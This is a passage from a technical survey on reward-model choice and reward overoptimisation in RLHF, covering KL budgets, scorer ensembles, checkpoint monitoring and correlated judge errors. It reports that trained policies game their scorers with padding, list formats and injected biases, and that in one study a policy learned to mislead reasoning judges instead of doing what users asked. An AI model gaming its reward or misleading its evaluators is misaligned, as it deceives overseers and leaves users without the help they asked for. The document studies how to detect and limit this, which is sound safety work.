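A scorer also has to give the policy's answers scores that differ enough for the policy to learn from them. Suppose four answers are listed from worst to best. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, and gets one of the six pairs wrong. The second model is less accurate, but the variance of its scores is 1,000 times larger.

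Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the scores for a policy's answers to the same prompt vary little, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the scores within a prompt, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. The variance depends on which answers the policy writes, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another.

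An experiment tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a separate reward model's scores as the true reward. A reward model that ranked every answer correctly but gave them similar scores improved the language model more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first two passes through the prompts, training on one imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

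The improvement after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with the average of variance and overall accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the choice of reward models, since Razin and colleagues had built one to have perfect accuracy but low variance. Accuracy still protects against reward hacking. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers.

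The source of the test answers also affected measured accuracy. A reward model trained only on other models' answers correctly ranked 76% of pairs of other models' answers, but only 59% of pairs of the policy's own. One trained only on the policy's answers correctly ranked 63% of pairs of other models' answers and 66% of pairs of the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers and low accuracy on the policy's own were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

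GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation, which compensates for scores that are close together. This cannot help when the scores are identical, and it magnifies the scorer's noise when the real differences are tiny. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge with 8 billion parameters was accurate on a fixed set of answers but gave nearly constant scores within each group late in training. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied scores and trained the best policy in the comparison. The paper checked this variation in only eight groups per judge, and the scores may have converged because the policy had already learned to score well with the larger judge.

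Some errors can even speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. If mediocre answers are much more common than excellent ones, scoring the mediocre answers correctly can draw the policy towards them, where it stalls. Scoring them too low sends it directly towards the excellent ones. The paper also proves that errors on sufficiently rare answers have little effect, but how rare they must be depends exponentially on the length of training. A loophole that is harmless in a short run may therefore matter if training continues for longer.

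### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Training a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers often choose one by its benchmark score. A typical benchmark gives the reward model several answers to each prompt and counts how often it ranks the best one first. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relationship between this accuracy and the quality of the trained policy.

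In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes to compare models trained with different reward models. They used nine leading reward models to choose preferred and rejected answers, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of choices, and collected 12,190 blind votes comparing the resulting models on Chatbot Arena. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. One of these four was trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model, while the third-best result came from a reward model with 7 billion parameters.

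Among these nine, scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the votes. Frick and colleagues built a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, whose best measures had a correlation of about 0.77 with the votes. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area.

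With only nine models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine results, which biases the best correlation upwards. They trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so the policy has less opportunity than in reinforcement learning to find new answers that the reward model scores too highly.

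*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) directly compared selection with reinforcement learning. In its benchmark, a reward model must pick the best of four answers, mostly to new prompts from real users. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of answers chosen by best-of-16 sampling.

Malik and colleagues then trained policies against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. Some reward models with low benchmark scores were poor choices, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Several of the highest-scoring reward models did worse because their base model or training prompts differed from the policy's. The same pattern appeared with other benchmarks. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's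 training recipe to their own base model and data instead of using the finished reward model.

Later work has only partly improved predictions of how well a policy will perform. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate better with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models and adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that are harmless under their theory. The adjustment usually improved the measure's correlation with the policy's gains, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

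A benchmark is therefore most useful for ruling out weak scorers. To choose among the rest, a developer can measure their accuracy and the spread of their scores on the policy's own answers, then run short training trials and compare the results on a reference measure. Short trials can still mislead. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the policy trained with one specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 on the reference measure but fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, the policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the judge was rated 542, so the better choice depended on when training stopped.

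## Deciding how far to optimise

The best policy may appear long before the score stops rising, so a developer needs a limit on optimisation. To set one, the developer needs to know how the reference measure changes as the policy moves away from its starting point.

### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this relationship in 2022. As their reference, they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each scorer, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO.

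Two formulas fitted the average gain in the reference score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they are

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the reference score rises at first, and β how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. (This β is a fitted coefficient, not the constant in the KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the start, so it cannot hold very close to that point.

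The reference score peaks where the derivative of the gain is zero:

- For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β).
- For reinforcement learning, α − β − β log d = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain there is βe^(α/β − 1).

Take invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.3 for best-of-n:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Reference gain |
|---|---|---|---|
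| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The gain peaks at 0.83 when n is about 43. By n = 1,000 it has dropped to 0.66, even though the selected answers' scores keep rising. The curve is flat near the top, so sampling 16 answers instead of 43 lowers the gain by only 0.03.

A developer can estimate α and β from a small trial, because the gain divided by d equals α − βd, which is a straight line in d. In the example, this ratio falls from 0.76 at n = 4 to 0.59 at n = 16, which implies a β of about 0.3. If measurement error reduced the gain at n = 16 from 0.80 to 0.75, the estimated best n would fall from 43 to about 20. The error would matter little, because the true gain at n = 20 is still 0.82. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes HedgeTune, a method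 that automates this kind of search by tuning n, or an equivalent setting, to stop near the peak.

Predicting the peak is harder for reinforcement learning because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak is at d = 10.3, or about 106 nats. Raising β by 10%, to 0.33, moves it to d = 7.6, or 58 nats, so a forecast based on data from early in a run can be far off. It is safer to save checkpoints, measure them against the reference during training, and assess the chosen one on fresh questions.

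### What moves the peak

Larger scorers had a smaller β, so the reference score peaked higher and after more optimisation. In the best-of-n example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 would move the peak from n = 43 to about n = 147 and raise the gain from 0.83 to 1. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues were able to use the same α for every scorer size and let only β vary.

More comparisons also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the reference score, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

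The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher reference score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both reference scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the scorer's score and the reference score was also nearly the same for both policies. This suggests that a developer could use a smaller policy to look for a stopping point, although a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence.

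Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of replacing the scorer during training. Suppose training has k stages, each with a new scorer, and each covers a distance of d/k. Each stage then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

gain = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10.3, the calculated gain is 3.1 for one stage and 7.4 for four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same for every new scorer and that the distances from each stage can be added together. It also implies that the highest possible gain grows in proportion to the number of stages, which cannot continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the stages become too short. Experiments with refreshed scorers are a better guide to the actual benefit.

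Their set-up leaves out several difficulties of real training. The labels contained no random errors, whereas human annotators often disagree. The scorers and the reference were all models of the GPT-3 family, so they may have shared mistakes that the comparison could not reveal. The experiment also could not measure any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. The rise and fall has appeared in many later experiments, but the fitted coefficients apply only to these models and prompts.

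### What a KL penalty does

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not improve quality at a given distance. At the same KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty got higher scores from the scorer than policies trained without one, but no higher reference scores. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

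The ideal effect of a penalty is easy to calculate. The policy that maximises average score minus the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

e^(score / penalty weight)

and rescales the results to add up to one. The earlier example with evasive, thorough and padded answers shows what this does. The scores were 0, 0.8 and 1, the true values were 0, 1 and 0.4, and the policy started by giving each kind a third of the time.

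| Penalty weight | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

A weight of 0.4 is close to the best choice. At 0.1, the policy is no better than before training, although its score has risen from 0.60 to 0.98.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make this calculation for a real policy before training it. The developer samples answers from the starting policy, reweights them by the formula, and computes the average score and the KL divergence at each penalty weight. In the paper, the estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. If the developer also has reference scores for the samples, they can apply the same sample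 weights to estimate how the reference measure should change. The paper suggests comparing candidate reward models this way, without training a policy on each.

The estimate becomes unreliable for weak penalties, because a few high-scoring samples then receive nearly all the weight. It also misses exploits that don't appear in the samples but that training could make common. It describes the best possible policy at each KL divergence, which actual training may not reach. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to the highest possible score at each KL divergence, but policies trained with PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO) scored well below it.

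A KL limit found with best-of-n does not carry over to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the reference score and to overoptimise. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same score from the scorer, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak reference score. A policy can also change its wording in ways that affect neither score, which increases KL divergence without optimising further against the scorer.

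### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the KL budget should depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The scorer learns from M comparisons, the policy may move K nats from its starting point, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that

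gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Two arguments support this. First, a policy that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. Second, M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

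The useful budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 1%, 100,000 comparisons set a limit of 7.6 nats and a gain of 3.9σ. A million comparisons raise the limit to 9.9 nats and the gain to 4.5σ, so ten times the data allows only 2.3 more nats and about 14% more gain. In best-of-n sampling, K is close to log n − 1 for large n, so ten times as many comparisons can support about ten times as many samples.

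This rule can help adjust a budget but can't set the first one. Nobody can measure p directly, because it stands for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. The theory also leaves a wide range for the budget at realistic numbers. Aouad and colleagues prove that well-chosen comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order, but this guarantee stops growing at K = log(p√(2M)). With 100,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, that is 1.5 nats, compared with 7.6 for the upper limit. In best-of-n terms, the useful budget could end anywhere from about 11 to about 5,400 samples.

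The theorem also explains a plateau better than a decline. In its best case, the scorer captures all the information in the comparisons, so further optimisation is wasted but harmless. Real scorers extrapolate badly, so optimising past the limit can also do harm.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference. They trained scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers from a fixed policy and recorded the highest average reference gain that best-of-n achieved at any n.

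Across ten of the smallest scorers, the predicted curve, based on √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain. Curves based on √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%, but one based on log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from the predicted curve. For the larger scorers, √(log M) fit better in tests on noise-free labels. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the predicted curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation.

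This is strong evidence that extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the budget rule, because the fits describe the peak's height, not its location. Each increase in comparisons also added new prompts, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

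### Overoptimisation without a separate scorer

Some methods, of which DPO is the best known, train the policy directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. DPO makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely than they were under the starting policy. The change in an answer's log-probability acts as an implicit reward.

Direct alignment methods such as DPO overoptimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence increased, the policies' win rate generally rose and then fell. With weak constraints,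 the win rate often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form they used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as their reinforcement learning curve. The rise and fall in win rate is therefore better established than the exact formula.

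Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the small number of answers that people compare. If the data contain two answers to a prompt and two annotators disagree about which is better, DPO's loss is lowest when training changes the probabilities of both answers by the same factor. The size of that factor doesn't affect the loss, so the policy can move nearly all its probability to a third answer that nobody has compared. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted probability to answers outside the data.

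Neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on the comparisons predicted the win rate among policies of the same size, so a developer still needs a separate reference measure to decide when to stop. Penalising length did not prevent overoptimisation. The 1-billion-parameter policies deteriorated almost immediately, whereas the largest policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Policy size mattered more than it did for Gao and colleagues, perhaps because the policy here also serves as the scorer. A stopping point found with a small DPO policy may therefore be too early for a large one.

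### Combining several scorers

A developer can also try to make the scorer safer to optimise. One approach is to train several reward models and treat high scores as less reliable when the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

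Suppose five scorers give a padded answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 7.0, and all give a plain answer 2.5. The padded answer wins on the mean, 3.0 to 2.5, because one faulty scorer outweighs the other four, but it loses on the lowest score, 1.9 to 2.5. It also loses, 1.0 to 2.5, when half the variance of each answer's scores is subtracted from their mean, because the variance is 4.0 for the padded answer and zero for the plain one.

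Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. A larger reward model provided the labels and the reference scores, and in some experiments they made 25% of the labels wrong. They found no overoptimisation in best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples when they used the lowest of the five scores or the mean minus a variance penalty. Using the mean alone led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. Combining the scores raised the final reference score by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels.

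Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO, where the two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single scorer, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its performance suffered. This is the best evidence that an ensemble can do more than early stopping, since the ensemble let the policy improve further before the scorer became misleading.

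Results on human comparisons were less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. On a summarisation task, they used these reward models for best-of-n and measured how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the starting policy's:

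| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90% |

Scorers with different pretraining made more varied mistakes than scorers with the same pretraining, so combining them helped more. Models trained with reinforcement learning still exploited mistakes that all the scorers shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble, about 50% of its answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the chances of error.

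The human data do not fully explain why the scorers rewarded these habits, since list formats were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble is useful for borderline answers, but that all the scorers can make the same error on answers far from their training data. Agreement between scorers is therefore least informative for these distant answers, which are the ones optimisation is most likely to produce.

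Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a version of this limit. As the number of scorers grows, a policy trained on their mean score approaches the policy that training on their expected score would produce, and it keeps any bias the scorers share. If half the variance of a scorer's error is shared and half is independent, averaging five scorers removes 40% of the variance, and adding more can never remove more than 50%.

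How cautious the combination should be depends on the KL penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula:

combined score = −b · log(average of e^(−score/b))

where b is the weight of the KL penalty. A very large b gives the mean and a very small one the lowest score, and an approximation in between gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2b. For the padded answer above, the combined score is 2.8 when b is 10 and 2.2 when b is 1. The padded answer therefore beats the plain one under a strong KL penalty and loses under a weak one. In other words, a developer who lets the policy move further should also give less credit to isolated high scores.

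### Other cautious objectives

Ensembles take extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid this by estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error marks an answer as unusual, and its score is lowered during best-of-n selection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy kept rising with n with this penalty, whereas it rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-n.

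This targets the weakness Eisenstein and colleagues found, since an answer can be unfamiliar even when every scorer rates it highly. It also risks penalising good but unusual answers, which may matter more for open-ended writing than for school mathematics.

Another option is soft best-of-n, which picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots from camera images and instructions, with 75 candidates for each choice. The benefit was modest, and no single degree of randomness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations across all the kinds of scorer error tested.

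A developer can also prepare for a whole range of possible scorers. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, assume that the true probability of preferring one answer to another lies within some radius ρ of the probability the scorer implies. If the scorer implies 70% and ρ is 0.05, the truth may be anywhere from 65% to 75%. They then minimise the loss under the least favourable possibility for every pair, which turns out to equal

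ordinary loss + ρ · b · (average size of h)

where b is again the weight of the KL penalty and h is how much training has changed the policy's log-odds between two answers. The objective therefore discourages the policy from developing strong new preferences when the scorer might be wrong about them.

In a small simulation with 12 possible answers per prompt and a ρ of 0.075, this reduced the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932, while the loss under the true preferences rose slightly, from 0.6923 to 0.6931. The robust policy was safe mainly because it had barely changed from the starting policy. The average size of h fell from 0.49 to 0.0025, and a policy identical to the starting one would also have a loss of 0.6931 (log 2).

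A smaller radius would let the policy learn more, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not know the scorer's true error in practice. They treat the radius as a setting to tune on validation data.

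## Watching for divergence from one iteration to the next

A KL budget or a cautious objective depends on an estimate of the scorer's error, and training can make that estimate outdated. Developers therefore have to keep measuring that error during the run, using at least some signals that do not depend on the scorer.

### What to record at each checkpoint

At each checkpoint, the policy answers a fixed set of prompts that training does not use. The developer then records:

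- the scorer's average score on these answers
- a reference measure on the same answers
- the gap between the two, or each one's change since the start if they use different scales
- how often suspected shortcuts appear, especially among the highest-scoring answers
- answer length and format
- results on capability tests with known answers
- the share of answers or verdicts that the grading program failed to read

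The answers have to be new each time, because earlier answers do not contain mistakes that the policy learned later.

| Score | Reference measure | Other signs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Length and format steady | Real improvement, or an error both measures share |
| Rises | Rises | Answers much longer or more alike | Both measures may reward the style |
| Rises | Level | Reference rejects more of the new gains | The policy is gaining mainly from the scorer's errors |
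| Rises | Falls | Shortcuts spreading | Overoptimisation |
| Level | Falls | Capability tests fall too | Damage that the scorer is too coarse to register |
| Jumps suddenly | Any | Unreadable answers or verdicts | A fault in the grading program |

Mahmoud and colleagues observed the third pattern. Every 25 training steps, they compared the training judge with their panel of three stronger judges on 300 test prompts per subject. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. They also measured how much of the latest gain the panel rejected:

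incorrect new credit = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

This rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A rate of 65% means that, of every 100 equally weighted criteria the judge newly credits, at most 35 have any support from the panel. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

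The rate can rise partly because real improvements become rarer, so the judge's random errors make up a larger share of the new credits. But quality probably did fall. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar signal for models that answer questions about images. They calculate the share of reward hacks among answers that score higher than the model's answers did before reinforcement learning. If this share is larger than the share among all answers, the score gains are concentrated in hacks, as they were in several of the settings tested. The measure leaves out whether the earlier answer was also a hack, so it cannot prove that training caused the hacking.

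Tests with known answers can show more directly when reward rises without a matching improvement at the task. In one of Yao and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to read charts earned reward only for the format of its answers. Its reward grew 4.7-fold, while its accuracy grew only 1.1-fold.

At least one reference measure should not use the training rubric, because a judge that grades by the rubric cannot detect what the rubric leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, a panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded by the rubric. When the same panel compared overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded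 answers for including something.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer calculates how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write the same kind of answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of the run.

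This makes the gap an easy way to notice that the policy has stopped learning the rubric, but it does not show whether the rubric is good. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model when it judged without the rubric.

Length, format and shortcut counts only cover problems that somebody has thought of. Wang and colleagues consider such counts useful for known weaknesses but unsustainable as a general defence, because each fix leaves other weaknesses for the model to exploit. They also warn that a diagnostic itself comes under optimisation pressure once developers use it as a penalty or to decide when to stop training. Reading a few dozen of the highest-scoring answers at each checkpoint is a simple way to find patterns that the counts don't yet cover.

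### How many human labels a check needs

Suppose people accept 60% of the starting policy's answers, and the developer wants to notice if the rate falls to 50%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of labels needed at each checkpoint:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 labels per checkpoint.

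| Fall to detect | Labels per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 95 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,529 |

With 30 labels per checkpoint, the same test would detect a fall from 60% to 50% only about 12% of the time, so finding no significant change in a sample this small is weak evidence that the rate held steady.

The developer can reduce the number of labels needed at each later checkpoint in two ways. One is to label more of the starting policy's answers, since every later comparison uses them. With 1,000 of those answers labelled, each later checkpoint needs about 240 labels. The other is to use the same prompts at every checkpoint and compare the answers prompt by prompt. If the verdicts at the two checkpoints being compared have a correlation of 0.5, about 190 prompts are enough.

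Frequent checks require more labels per check to keep false alarms rare. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing the rate to 0.25% per check keeps the overall chance at about 5%, but each check then needs about 730 labels instead of 385. Few developers can collect that many every 25 steps. It is more practical to track signals that don't need human labels at every checkpoint, and to collect human labels at a few planned points and whenever those signals change.

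### Why a second judge may share the scorer's errors

Most developers use another language model as the frequent reference measure. This works only if the second judge rejects the bad answers that the scorer accepts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that both accept the same false claim as

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

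where p₁ and p₂ are the judges' false-accept rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 4%, so the second judge misses one in five of the first one's errors. If the correlation is 0.3, both accept 8.8%, and the second judge misses 44% of them.

A common precaution is to choose a second judge from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on five datasets, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.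 The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is better than relying on family names.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They show both models a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they have shared an error. A developer could adapt this by asking two judges whether an answer meets a criterion and, separately, whether it fails to. The check misses cases in which both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one.

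Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open, and 100 people had labelled each pair. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × correlation] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

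At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs. Some of the correlation comes from pairs that are hard or ambiguous for everyone, but Kohli estimates that this explains only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

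Judges can share errors even when they work differently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary LLM judges with two classifiers that return probabilities without writing any reasoning. On the errors one classifier made most confidently, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these errors may reflect strictness, because most of the judges gave lower ratings than people did on most of the graded scales. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between accurate models and between models from the same developer. A stronger judge from the scorer's own developer may therefore be less independent of the scorer than it seems.

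The most serious case is when training finds errors that the scorer and the reference share. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model as the reference and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the judges gave a score immediately, the policy's score from the judges rose while its score from the reference fell, so the reference detected the problem. When the judges reasoned first, both scores rose. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policy had learned to mislead the judges instead of doing what users asked.

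The reference judge helped train the smaller judges, so it is not surprising that they shared a weakness. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in training. When GPT-4.1 was the judge in a public benchmark's creative-writing test, it rated the policy's answers above a stronger model's about 90% of the time. So even when the score and an LLM reference rise together, people still need to read the answers.

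### Watching known biases take hold

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, which makes it hard to test warning signals. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this with CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers add a known bias to the judge:

training score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the favoured feature, otherwise 0)

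The clean score comes from an ordinary LLM judge, so it is a reference, not ground truth. Two of the researchers scored 24 training steps themselves, and the clean score differed from theirs by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO on instruction following (the VerInstruct dataset) and medical questions (HealthBench). They tried four biases on each dataset, one per run. The biases favoured particular words, a particular structure, a warm closing tone, and praise for the answer itself.

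The researchers used two signals to define the onset of hacking. The *reward gap* is the average difference between the training score and the clean score. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means a fifth of the answers earned it. *Shortcut prevalence* is the share of answers with the feature among those with a training score of at least 0.99. After smoothing both signals over five steps, they found the first step at which both passed their thresholds. They repeated this for 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset.

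Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

| Dataset | Favoured feature | Onset (range across thresholds) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Structure | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

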